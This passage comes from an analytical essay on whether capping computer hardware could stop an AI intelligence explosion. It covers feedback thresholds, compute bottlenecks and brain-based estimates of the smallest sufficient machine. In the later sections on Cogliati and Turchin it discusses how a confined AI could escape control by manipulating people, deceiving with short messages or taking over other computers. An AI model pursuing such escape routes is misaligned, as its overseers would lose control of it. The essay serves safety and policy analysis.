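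They propose a test for runaway growth in which an operator would record benchmark scores, plot the speed of improvement against capability on logarithmic scales, and raise the alarm if the slope stayed above 1. Ord's analysis casts doubt on this test. He shows that if growth may not follow a simple power law, nobody can tell from returns over a finite period whether a process will explode, because the curve could later bend in either direction.

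The choice of scale is also a problem, as it was for Hutter's score. In Ord's example, a system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity as its reliability approaches 100%, but this means only that the system has mastered that set of tasks.

### The time each round takes

In the equations so far, improvement is continuous. In practice, a person or an AI has to design, train and test each successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether the growth curve can ever become vertical.

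If every round of self-improvement takes a month, a system completes only finitely many rounds by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability never becomes infinite, however steep the feedback. For capability to become infinite in a finite period, the rounds must shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into that period. Ord illustrates this with an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, and so on, and the total never exceeds four years.

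Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. He expects growth to accelerate while machines take over from people and the loop gets shorter, then to become steadily exponential at machine speed, and finally to plateau.

Growth can still be far too fast for safety without becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose a system's score starts at 2 and each round adds the square of the current score. At one round a month, the score rises to 6, 42, 1,806, and then about 3.3 million in four months.

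A minimum generation time also gives an overseer a distinct point at which to inspect each successor before switching it on. Limited hardware lengthens the time between generations if each round includes training a large model. It has much less effect on quicker loops, such as a system rewriting the tools and instructions around an unchanged model, which can take seconds. Ord expects those loops to stop producing gains quickly if the model stays the same. He suggests that governments might require AI developers to report their generation times.

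### A threshold that computing power does not move

The threshold form of the hardware proposal assumes that a small enough machine stays below the bootstrap threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold of this kind from a model with an explicit delay, and computing power does not appear in it. His "reproduction number" is

*χa*/*σ*.

The numerator is the recursive gain *a* times the fraction *χ*. The gain *a* is how much a small rise in AI capability would increase the productivity of later research if none of the increase were lost. The fraction *χ* is how much of that gain remains after testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. The denominator *σ* is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. If *a* is 2, *χ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 0.8, the ratio is 1.25, and a small improvement grows from one generation to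 the next. If *σ* is 1.25 instead, the ratio is 0.8 and the effect fades over successive generations.

Computing power drops out because more research per month brings more improvements per month but also uses up the easy ideas faster. In the basic model, with no losses on the way to the next system, Burtsev's number is *r*. A developer who halves a system's hardware therefore slows it down but leaves it on the same side of the threshold.

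The effect of a small improvement grows at a rate of at most ln(*χa*/*σ*) divided by the delay, however much computing power a developer adds. If the reproduction number *χa*/*σ* is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the effect takes at least ten months to double.

Burtsev ran scenarios in which research gets harder as capability approaches a fixed upper limit. He placed AGI halfway to that limit and artificial superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, 80% of the way. All the scenarios start from 2026. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years and superintelligence another 72. With the strongest feedback he tried, AGI takes four and a half years and superintelligence follows in less than six months. The upper limit is the same in both cases, so a ceiling above the dangerous level does not prevent a fast approach, as in the example with 13 doublings.

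In the scenario with the weakest feedback, the reproduction number stays below 1, so improvements die away. Superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback.

These dates are illustrative. Burtsev chose the gain, the survival fraction and the hardening of research to produce different kinds of behaviour, and he says no direct measurements constrain these three values. He picked the half-year delay as plausible, and set the baseline so that AGI without feedback would arrive in 2050, broadly in line with expert surveys.

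In Burtsev's minimal model, computing power does not move the threshold, but he qualifies this result. More computing power might let a developer test more of the AI's proposals, which raises *χ*. It might also strengthen the gain or shorten the cycle. A severe hardware limit could then push a system below the threshold by leaving it unable to check its own ideas. Hardware also limits which capabilities a developer can use. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs a hundred times the computing power of AGI, and progress stalls until enough is available. But better algorithms reduce the requirement, and the factor of a hundred is an assumption.

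In his model, a rule that keeps every machine below the threshold for sustained self-improvement could fail if the machines, or their owners, share what they find. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so neither can sustain self-improvement alone. If each also passes improvements to the other with a strength of 0.4, the pair has a combined number of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

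### Compute bottlenecks

So far this section has assumed that AI researchers need only processors to run on. AI research also needs experiments, and large ones use a lot of computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could accelerate its own progress without additional hardware. If the objection holds, it strengthens the case that a hardware limit would work, because an AI on capped hardware would run short of computing power for experiments however good its software became.

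Economists describe how well one input can replace another by a number called the elasticity of substitution, written *s* here. With equal weights on research computing *K* and labour *L*, research output per month is

*F* = (½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*s*.

For *s* = 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes *F* = 2*KL*/(*K* + *L*). With one unit each of computing and AI labour, output is 1. If computing stays fixed while AI labour grows, output approaches 2, because *K* + *L* becomes almost equal to *L*. Even unlimited AI labour therefore only doubles the rate of research. The result is quite different at higher elasticities.

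| Labour multiplied by | Output if *s* = 0.5 | Output if *s* = 1 | Output if *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Without limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

A system with *r* = 2 ran away in the basic model. With *s* = 0.5, however, doubling its software no longer speeds up research once output is close to its cap, so each further doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. Even at *s* = 1, a bottleneck can prevent runaway growth. If computing has two thirds of the weight, doubling the AI labour raises output by only 26%, and *r* has to exceed 3 before growth accelerates.

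The doubling in the first column depends on the system's starting ratio of computing to labour. Under the same formula, output can rise elevenfold before levelling off if the system starts with ten units of computing per unit of labour, but by only 10% if it starts with a tenth of a unit. A cap on hardware moves a project towards the second case, so it can create a bottleneck that a large data centre would not have.

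Research labour can compensate for a shortage of experiments through better design, more careful selection or smaller runs. If a researcher can predict the result of a large training run from one a thousandth of its size, the computing needed for one large run is enough for a thousand small ones. This gives a single boost, however large. To escape the bottleneck permanently, the AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

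Forethought has also simulated progress with computing power held constant. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* concludes that in the first year after AI takes over the research, progress could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been and might be more than ten times as fast, but will not be thirty times as fast without a major change of method. Three years of progress in one year means six years of software progress, because about half of recent gains came from more hardware. The researchers call the exact figures "obviously not to be trusted". Even so, a three- to tenfold speedup on constant hardware would matter to anyone relying on a hardware limit, though a large company's constant hardware is very different from one small machine.

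### What the data say

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first attempt to measure the elasticity at leading AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, during which computing became much cheaper relative to staff. If a company responds by shifting its spending heavily towards computing, the two inputs are good substitutes, but if it keeps using them in nearly the same proportion, it needs both.

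They ran the comparison in two ways and got opposite answers:

- Counting research computing as a plain quantity, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. Labour replaces computing easily, and a shortage of hardware would not stop an explosion.
- Counting the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models, they estimated −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

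The results differ because the largest models grew so quickly that experiments at the frontier became more expensive, even though each unit of computing became cheaper.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. For the second, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. With only the data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a margin of error that included 1.

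Both have the further problem that all four companies were adding computing power rapidly during those years. The hardware proposal concerns a situation no company has ever been in, where AI labour increases thousands of times over while computing power stays fixed.

Whitfill and Wu's theory is more useful than their estimates. They show that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then already be on course for an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion depends on whether *r* exceeds 1.

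Evidence on *r* is mixed. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2024 survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, which found that *r* could exceed 1 but varied across kinds of software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, read the evidence as suggesting that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A post titled *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more doubtful about the existing data. According to an automatically generated summary beneath it, allowing for compute bottlenecks (the two-thirds weighting described above) cuts the effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. The post proposes experiments such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and separating gains due to better data from gains due to better algorithms.

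Economists have continued this work in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and eight colleagues. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, describes the paper in a 2026 note as a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research, written to help forecast whether progress will accelerate. Burtsev reports that the paper independently reaches a threshold of 1 much like his own, expressed in economic elasticities. The agreement suggests that the form of the condition does not depend on one author's choice of equations, but it does not make the numbers any less uncertain.

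| Quantity | How anyone knows it |
|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | Estimated from past software progress, with values on both sides of 1 |
| Elasticity between labour and computing | Estimated by Whitfill and Wu, with contradictory results |
| Burtsev's gain, survival fraction and hardening of research | Assumed |
| Jafari and colleagues' exponent *p* | Left for operators to estimate from their own records |
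| Generation time | Measurable inside a laboratory |
| Height of the ceiling | Roughly estimated by Forethought, with a range of six powers of ten |

### Sceptics of an explosion

Long before these estimates, Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that a mind would get high returns from using its intelligence to improve itself. He drew evidence from human evolution, in which our ancestors' brains grew several times larger over a few million years. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped enlarging them if the benefits had fallen off steeply. He inferred that returns on better minds do not diminish sharply between apes and humans.

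The inference is weak when applied to a fixed machine, because a brain that grows is adding hardware. Evolution was also improving the brain's design at the same time, and the effects of size and design are hard to separate using the fossil record. The argument supports the view that more capable minds are possible, but it provides little evidence of how much a brain of constant size could have gained.

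The philosopher David Thorstad takes the other side in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an explosion needs sustained, accelerating growth, and that supporters have not given the strong evidence that such a strong claim requires. He is doubtful partly because good ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of a process can hold back the rest, and large increases in computing power have often brought only modest, steady gains in performance.

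The best-known example, computer chips, shows that ideas can get much harder to find and still come fast enough for growth to accelerate, provided that the number of researchers grows along with the results. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) reported that doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise is about four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled some twenty times over the same period. That is a return of roughly five doublings of density per doubling of effort, far above the critical value of 1. The figure cannot stand in for *r*, because chips are a different technology from AI software, and chip researchers also had growing budgets for equipment.

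Thorstad's point about modest gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. Ord notes that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, as measured by the odds of winning. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. Neither scale is the single correct one, so the shape of a progress curve is weak evidence for or against an explosion.

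The bottleneck argument is the strongest of the three because it fits fixed hardware exactly. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on this point.

Sebastian Benthall was sceptical for a different reason in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom. Bostrom had described the speed of an explosion as the effort applied to improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Benthall argued that achieving goals depends on predicting the world, and he modelled prediction as Bayesian reasoning, in which a reasoner revises its beliefs as evidence comes in. Such a reasoner cannot improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself, because it soon needs more data or computing power. He concluded that policy should focus on access to data and its storage.

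If he is right, a limit on hardware and data would work well. But he shows that a good reasoner gains little from rewriting itself, and a real program may start far from that level. Forethought tried to estimate this gap, the software headroom. Better methods can also get more out of the data a system already has, as with the marker hidden in a table. And some dangerous skills, such as finding flaws in computer code, need little new information about the outside world.

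In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea that a small system in one place could overtake everybody else. He said that past growth came from many innovations, most of them small, which spread through the whole economy. A single project would have to outpace the combined efforts of a world that shares its discoveries, so on his view an isolated machine is the least likely place for explosive growth to start.

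Hanson's case is weaker for a modern AI system, because its learned parameters already contain much of what the rest of the world has discovered. It therefore starts with the benefits of trade, even if it is later isolated. The rest of his argument still holds, and Burtsev's example of two laboratories expresses it mathematically. If improvements come mainly from sharing, an isolated machine is relatively safe, but a network of small machines may sustain growth that none of them could sustain alone.

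An AI may gain a lot from improving itself even if its improvements don't help it make further ones. Alexey Turchin argued this in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, which also considers a system confined by its developers. He accepted that returns diminish at each level where an AI could improve, such as its hardware, learning and code. But gains at different levels multiply. If a confined system made its code, learning method, stock of knowledge and use of memory each three times as effective, and the gains were independent, it would be 81 times as effective overall. Turchin thought such a combination of modest, one-off improvements could produce a mild form of superintelligence without recursion. Whether an 81-fold gain is dangerous depends on how capable the system was at the start.

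## Estimates of the smallest machine that would be enough

A hardware limit is safe only if it is below the size of the smallest machine that could run a dangerous system, even with the best program anyone might find. Setting a safe limit therefore requires a lower bound on that size, meaning an argument that no smaller machine could be dangerous, whatever program it ran. Most published estimates start from the human brain, which can supply only an upper bound on the size needed.

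### What a working brain shows

People think with brains, so whatever computing a brain does is enough for human thought, but some other design might need far less. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) considers four ways of estimating a sufficient computing speed and warns that none of them leads directly to the minimum. In a summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is steel. You could work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to replace the steel without learning whether a better builder could manage with 10,000.

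Chess suggests that a machine can outperform people with a network much smaller than a human brain. A neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters can probably play better than any person, while even a honey bee has about a billion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes a 2018 remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that science might turn out the same way. Christiano found it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for research, would be much better at it than people.

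### Counting the brain's operations

Carlsmith put most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method. It estimates the computing needed to model the signals between brain cells closely enough to reproduce what people can do. Nerve cells, or neurons, signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass to other neurons through synapses. The calculation goes like this:

1. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.
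2. A neuron fires on average 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes cross synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of one spike on the receiving neuron takes 1 to 100 FLOP. A simple model needs about one, and the factor of 100 leaves room for complications.
4. Multiplying these gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

The same total allows each of the brain's 10<sup>11</sup> neurons 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to compute whether to fire. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within this range too. He also expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little, because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precise. Older estimates were often higher because they assumed faster firing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 200 operations per second for each synapse, which gives 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second for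 10<sup>14</sup> synapses.

The other methods scatter more widely.

| Starting point | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| The retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Communication inside the brain, compared with supercomputers | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
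| The brain's 20 watts, spent at Landauer's limit | At most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%. He had consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. Neuroscientists have had a map of a small worm's 302 neurons since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. He also describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and alter everything in it, but the methods did not give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

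Carlsmith found the reasons to expect a lower figure stronger than the reasons to expect a higher one. Neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. These reasons matter most for a hardware limit, and they mean that the smallest sufficient machine could fall below even 10<sup>13</sup>, the bottom of his range.

### One gaming computer

Byrnes estimated what hardware could run an AI that does science as well as John von Neumann, once the method has been widely known for about three years. He gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming computer sold in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

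He started from Carlsmith's calculation but used lower figures. He thought the evidence favoured 10<sup>14</sup> synapses over 10<sup>15</sup>, and a firing rate nearer 0.1 than 1 a second, so he estimated 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> spikes through synapses a second. He counted one FLOP for each of these, partly because one published account describes neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, using little more than the logical operations AND and OR. This gives at most 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, close to the card's 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

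Byrnes considers this figure very conservative, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods would not need to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. He cites the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that ran at 3 megahertz. Imitating it with perfect accuracy strained a 3-gigahertz PC, but imitations that were good enough to play had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes would cut the brain figure by perhaps another factor of 100 on these grounds, though he admits he does not justify the size of the cut.

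For memory, he estimated how much a person has learned:

1. About a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a large language model also has, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip.
2. Engineers could probably compress GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to 100 gigabytes. It holds perhaps 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person, so the person's share is about one gigabyte.
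3. Ten times that, for the whole cortex, is 10 gigabytes, or roughly 100 billion bits.

As a check, Byrnes noted that a person would accumulate 10 gigabytes by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which struck him as rather high. The estimate implies a thousand synapses for every bit. Byrnes explains this by saying that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

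A commenter on the post objected that the second step assumes most of the answer. It assumes that a 2022 language model already contains everything human-level language requires, which nobody knew to be true.

### Sparse connections and slow memory

Jacob Cannell, who has written about the computing efficiency of brains, accepted the figure of 10<sup>14</sup> spikes a second but rejected the comparison with the card. A graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large tables of numbers with few zeros. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, so a table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros, and the card would spend most of its operations on them. Cannell estimated that running a brain model this way would take 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, more than a thousand times what the card can do.

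He also thought the card would spend most of its time waiting for data. The card has to fetch each connection strength from memory before using it, and it can fetch about 10<sup>12</sup> bytes a second. One brain-sized model that performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and needs a byte for each would therefore require a hundred cards. Hennessy (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that parallel processing hides the delay in reaching memory but does not lift the limit on bandwidth. A data centre can partly avoid this limit by running many copies of a model together, since one fetch then serves them all. A lone system on a capped machine has no other copies to share each fetch, so a cap on memory bandwidth might hold it back more than a cap on FLOP/s.

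Byrnes replied that the system would not need to fetch 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. If a person's knowledge fits in 10 gigabytes, the card can read all of it a hundred times a second. People also use only a small share of their memories at any moment.

Cannell replied that compact storage requires more computing. A program that stores a three-dimensional scene in highly compressed form may have to use every parameter to compute a single point, while a bulkier version looks the point up. If so, compressing the brain's knowledge into 10 gigabytes would raise the number of operations far above 10<sup>14</sup>.

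Byrnes tested whether uncompressed storage saves operations by comparing the brain with GPT-3, treating the brain's storage as uncompressed and GPT-3's as compressed. He guessed that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3, about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, does roughly the work of a 0.3-second thought. The brain's language areas would use about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP in that time, ten times as much, so the uncompressed storage did not seem to save any operations. Cannell repeated the calculation with other figures and found the two about equal, but he pointed out that the brain had learned from perhaps a hundredth as much text. The comparison is loose, since nobody knows what counts as one thought for GPT-3. If it is roughly right, the extra storage helps more with learning than with thinking, and a self-improving system has to do both.

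Others estimated that a much bigger machine would be needed. David Dalrymple (davidad) argued for 1,000 operations per synapse per second, or 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second for the whole brain. A chip engineer counted one byte for each of 68 trillion connections and concluded that a brain-sized system needs about 960 data-centre cards, mainly for their memory. Byrnes thought this copied the brain too literally, because programs that recognise speech and images or control robots already use a hundred to a hundred thousand times less memory. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 108 forecasts for a less demanding kind of human-level AI was 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

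In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit on memory from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The books alone might take 3 gigabytes or substantially more. Byrnes also conceded that he had confused useful knowledge with the capacity to store it. A good learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of ideas that mostly turn out to be false.

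He kept both of his main probability estimates, saying that his other guesses left enough margin. But the correction matters for the machine he chose, an RTX 4090. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes would not fit, and reading it all once would take a tenth of a second even at the card's full bandwidth. His argument therefore now depends much more on the claim that most memories are dormant.

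Another doubt is that evolution may have built a great deal of fine-tuned machinery into the brain, as though it had trained a learning program over millions of lifetimes. If so, programmers' software might remain far less efficient than the brain for a long time. Byrnes mostly rejects this, because he thinks a small team could find the essential design by trial and error. Built-in machinery would make the program take longer to find, but it would not raise the amount of computing that is enough to run it, because the brain's own total already includes that machinery.

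The first human-level AI might be so inefficient that it needs one of the world's largest computers, in which case a much looser limit would stop it. Byrnes doubts this too, since researchers do far more of their experimenting on small clusters than on large ones. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guessed that for the kind of AI he expects, it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one that is superintelligent. If so, regulators would have little time to tighten a limit they had set too high.

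### A home computer from 1995

Yudkowsky's guesses are far lower. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in late 2021, he said a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent intelligence, at human speed, onto a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He "wouldn't be surprised" if the smallest machine on which human programmers could do the same was a home computer from 1995, though he thought they might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close.

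Byrnes knew of no written justification for either figure. The transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky contains an argument against estimates based on the brain. We know in detail how people and computers use energy, so it is obvious that the energy use of one is no guide to that of the other. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who knew in detail how the first AGI will use computation would find the brain just as poor a guide to the amount the AGI will need. This argument weakens Carlsmith's and Byrnes's figures as predictions, but it gives no particular support to the 286 estimate.

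Byrnes objects that the 286 has too little memory. The chip can address at most 16 megabytes, and no program, however good, can store more than that. He suspects that the world is too complicated to capture in 16 megabytes, and that a 286 is too slow to compensate by working things out afresh each time. He also cites a critic's point that human-speed vision takes at least a few operations per pixel per frame, which already exceeds the chip's clock speed.

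The vision argument does not apply to a system that handles only text. The memory argument is the right kind of argument for a safe limit, because it tries to show that the machine has no room for something a system must have. But nobody knows how much knowledge a dangerous system must have. Turing thought 125 megabytes would be enough for his imitation game, about eight times what the 286 can address, and a program that only breaks into computers might need much less. The argument also fails once a disk is attached. Many home computers of 1995 had 16 megabytes of memory or less, but their hard disks held hundreds of megabytes.

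### A criticality test for computers

Josh Cogliati tried to find the missing lower bound in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, which Cogliati (2025) describes as an earlier draft of a longer paper. He compares the problem to handling uranium, which people can do safely because engineers use nuclear criticality safety to work out which amounts and arrangements could sustain a chain reaction. No equivalent discipline exists for computers. Cogliati would like a function that takes a machine's architecture, speed, memory and running time and returns whether an AGI could take off on it. Even one that worked only for some machines would be useful. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a function, because the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory.

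Cogliati imagines that a damaged alien probe drifts into the solar system carrying designs for computers and programs to run on them. We would have to decide how powerful a computer we dared to give an unknown program. Setting a hardware limit involves the same decision, because the limit must hold whatever the software turns out to be. Even a small program could be dangerous. He guesses that 64 KiB of code (65,536 bytes) has room for basic physics and for a program that trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models.

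He ranked five machines.

| Machine | FLOP/s | Memory | Cogliati's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer | 25 thousand | 64 KiB | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer | 160 million | 8 MiB | Probably safe from creating an AGI by accident |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer | 13.5 billion | 4 GiB | Unknown |
| Watson, an IBM system of 2011 | 80 trillion | 16 TiB | Probably dangerous |
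| A top-ten supercomputer of 2023 | 60 quadrillion (60 petaFLOPS) | 1,000 TiB | Almost certainly dangerous |

The last machine is 2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> times as fast as the first. An equally wide range for the mass of uranium needed to sustain a chain reaction would run from one gram to 2.4 million tonnes.

Better neuroscience could narrow the gap only by lowering the dangerous end. Cogliati got 60 petaFLOPS by tripling Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. If he had tripled Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s instead, the dangerous end would be 3 petaFLOPS, and the safe end would still be the Commodore 64.

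The analogy also does not extend to experiments. Physicists can approach a critical mass in small steps while watching the neutron count, but Cogliati notes that building an AGI to see whether it takes off is rather dangerous. He suggests safer tests, such as finding the weakest computer that can play expert chess or Go. Another would measure how much computing a program needs to design a self-copying machine, like von Neumann's, inside a simulated grid with unfamiliar rules. A success in any such test would show that a particular machine is enough, which again gives an upper bound on the smallest one, and for a different task.

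Cogliati's argument for the Commodore 64 starts from the idea that an AI could escape control by manipulating people, its physical surroundings or other computers. He reasons that manipulating people requires fluent language and manipulating physical surroundings requires simulation, and that 64 KiB of memory is too little for either.

He notes that a plain list of 10,000 English words takes 75,880 bytes, and that a typical person knows about 20,000 words. Even 512 KiB would hold only about 5,000 words if each word's meaning were stored as 100 one-byte numbers, as language software often does. SHRDLU, an early program that conversed about toy blocks, used roughly 512 KiB and knew fewer than 500 words. These figures make fluent conversation on a Commodore 64 very unlikely, but they depend on how the words are stored. Compressing the 10,000-word list to half its size would let it fit in the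 machine's memory with some room left. A system can also deceive someone without being fluent, since a short, plausible message may be enough.

His simulation argument is weaker. He considers a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 particles and stores nine four-byte numbers for each particle, at both the beginning and the end. This takes 72,000 bytes, just over what the machine has. A program that overwrote the old state as it ran would need about half as much and would fit. People also routinely change their surroundings without simulating molecules.

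Neither argument covers the third route, taking over other machines. Cogliati says that computer viruses have done this for decades, and they need neither conversation nor physics to do it. He is highly confident that a world of Commodore 64s would not create a rogue AGI by accident, but he specifies machines without a network connection, so part of the safety comes from isolation.

Cogliati bases his case for the Cray-1 on experience. Programmers have had that much computing power for almost half a century, and on ordinary desktops since the late 1990s, without producing an AGI. Evolution also hasn't produced general intelligence in the fruit fly, whose 50 million synapses give it roughly comparable resources. But a self-improving AI could be a better programmer than humans or natural selection, and could find programs they missed. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that people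 are unlikely to create an AGI on such a machine by accident, which fits Cogliati's wording, "safe from accidental creating an AGI". In a comment under Byrnes's post, a writer who links to Cogliati's paper as their own draft says it would be very hard to prove that a 1995 home computer could not become a seed AGI.

By May 2026, Cogliati treated the minimum as a physical constant that may be impossible to determine. In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, he writes that he, Yudkowsky and Byrnes all estimate that a current high-end personal computer or less is probably enough for AGI. He contrasts this with a MIRI proposal to restrict hardware of 15,840 teraFLOP/s or more, about 160 times Byrnes's figure for the brain. Cogliati thinks MIRI meant that limit to prevent superintelligence, not AGI.

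### Running a system and creating one

All the brain-based figures are for the compute needed to run a system, and training it can take far more. Open Philanthropy's summary gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much.

Training a person takes much less computation, relative to a year of that person's work, than training an AI does. Byrnes points out that raising a competent engineer takes about 20 years of brain activity, which is 20 times what the engineer then uses in a year of work. The analyst Holden Karnofsky suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference. Some people think that a human-sized brain could usefully keep learning for millions of years, and that people stop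 early only because they die.

With Byrnes's 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, 20 years of learning comes to about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which one RTX 4090 could perform in 24 years. If the ratio is 300 million instead, the same card would need more than 300 million years. In the first case, a small machine could produce a dangerous system by itself. In the second, it could only run one trained elsewhere, and a limit on starting size that excluded large trained models would provide most of the protection.

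Byrnes doubts that the ratio matters much for regulation. He expects trained models to leak eventually, and adjusting a leaked model takes far less computing than training a new one. A commenter replied that if rules stopped large training runs, AGI would be delayed until someone could train it secretly on modest equipment, which might take a long time. Both points can be true, because a model can't leak until someone has trained it.

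The distinction matters most for Yudkowsky's claim about the 286. In his example, a superintelligence writes the program, presumably on a computer much larger than a 286. If every computer were a 286, there would be no superintelligence to write it. His claim is therefore a strong objection to capping one machine while others stay large, but a very weak objection to capping all of them.

Cogliati called Watson probably dangerous partly because he thought it could have trained LaMDA, a Google chatbot model he considered close to AGI, in under a year. He assumed that Google had trained LaMDA at 123 teraFLOPS for 57.7 days, but 123 teraFLOPS was the speed of a single chip, and Google used 1,024 of them. Cannell puts the training of GPT-3, a model of similar size, at 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which would have taken Watson about 120 years. Watson had ample memory to run LaMDA but could not have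 trained it in any useful time.

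## How much more the same hardware can do each year

The same amount of computing can now train a more capable model than it could when GPT-3 was built. GPT-3 took 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, took about as much and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Anson Ho makes this comparison in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. From it and the scores of other GPT models, he estimates that software efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year.

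The simple claim is therefore false, but how quickly software increases what the same hardware can do is still uncertain. At 1.1× a year, a decade of better software would be equivalent to having less than three times the hardware, and a hardware limit would remain mostly effective. At 60× a year, the limit would become mostly ineffective within months. Published estimates, including their margins of error, cover that whole range.

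### How researchers measure the rate

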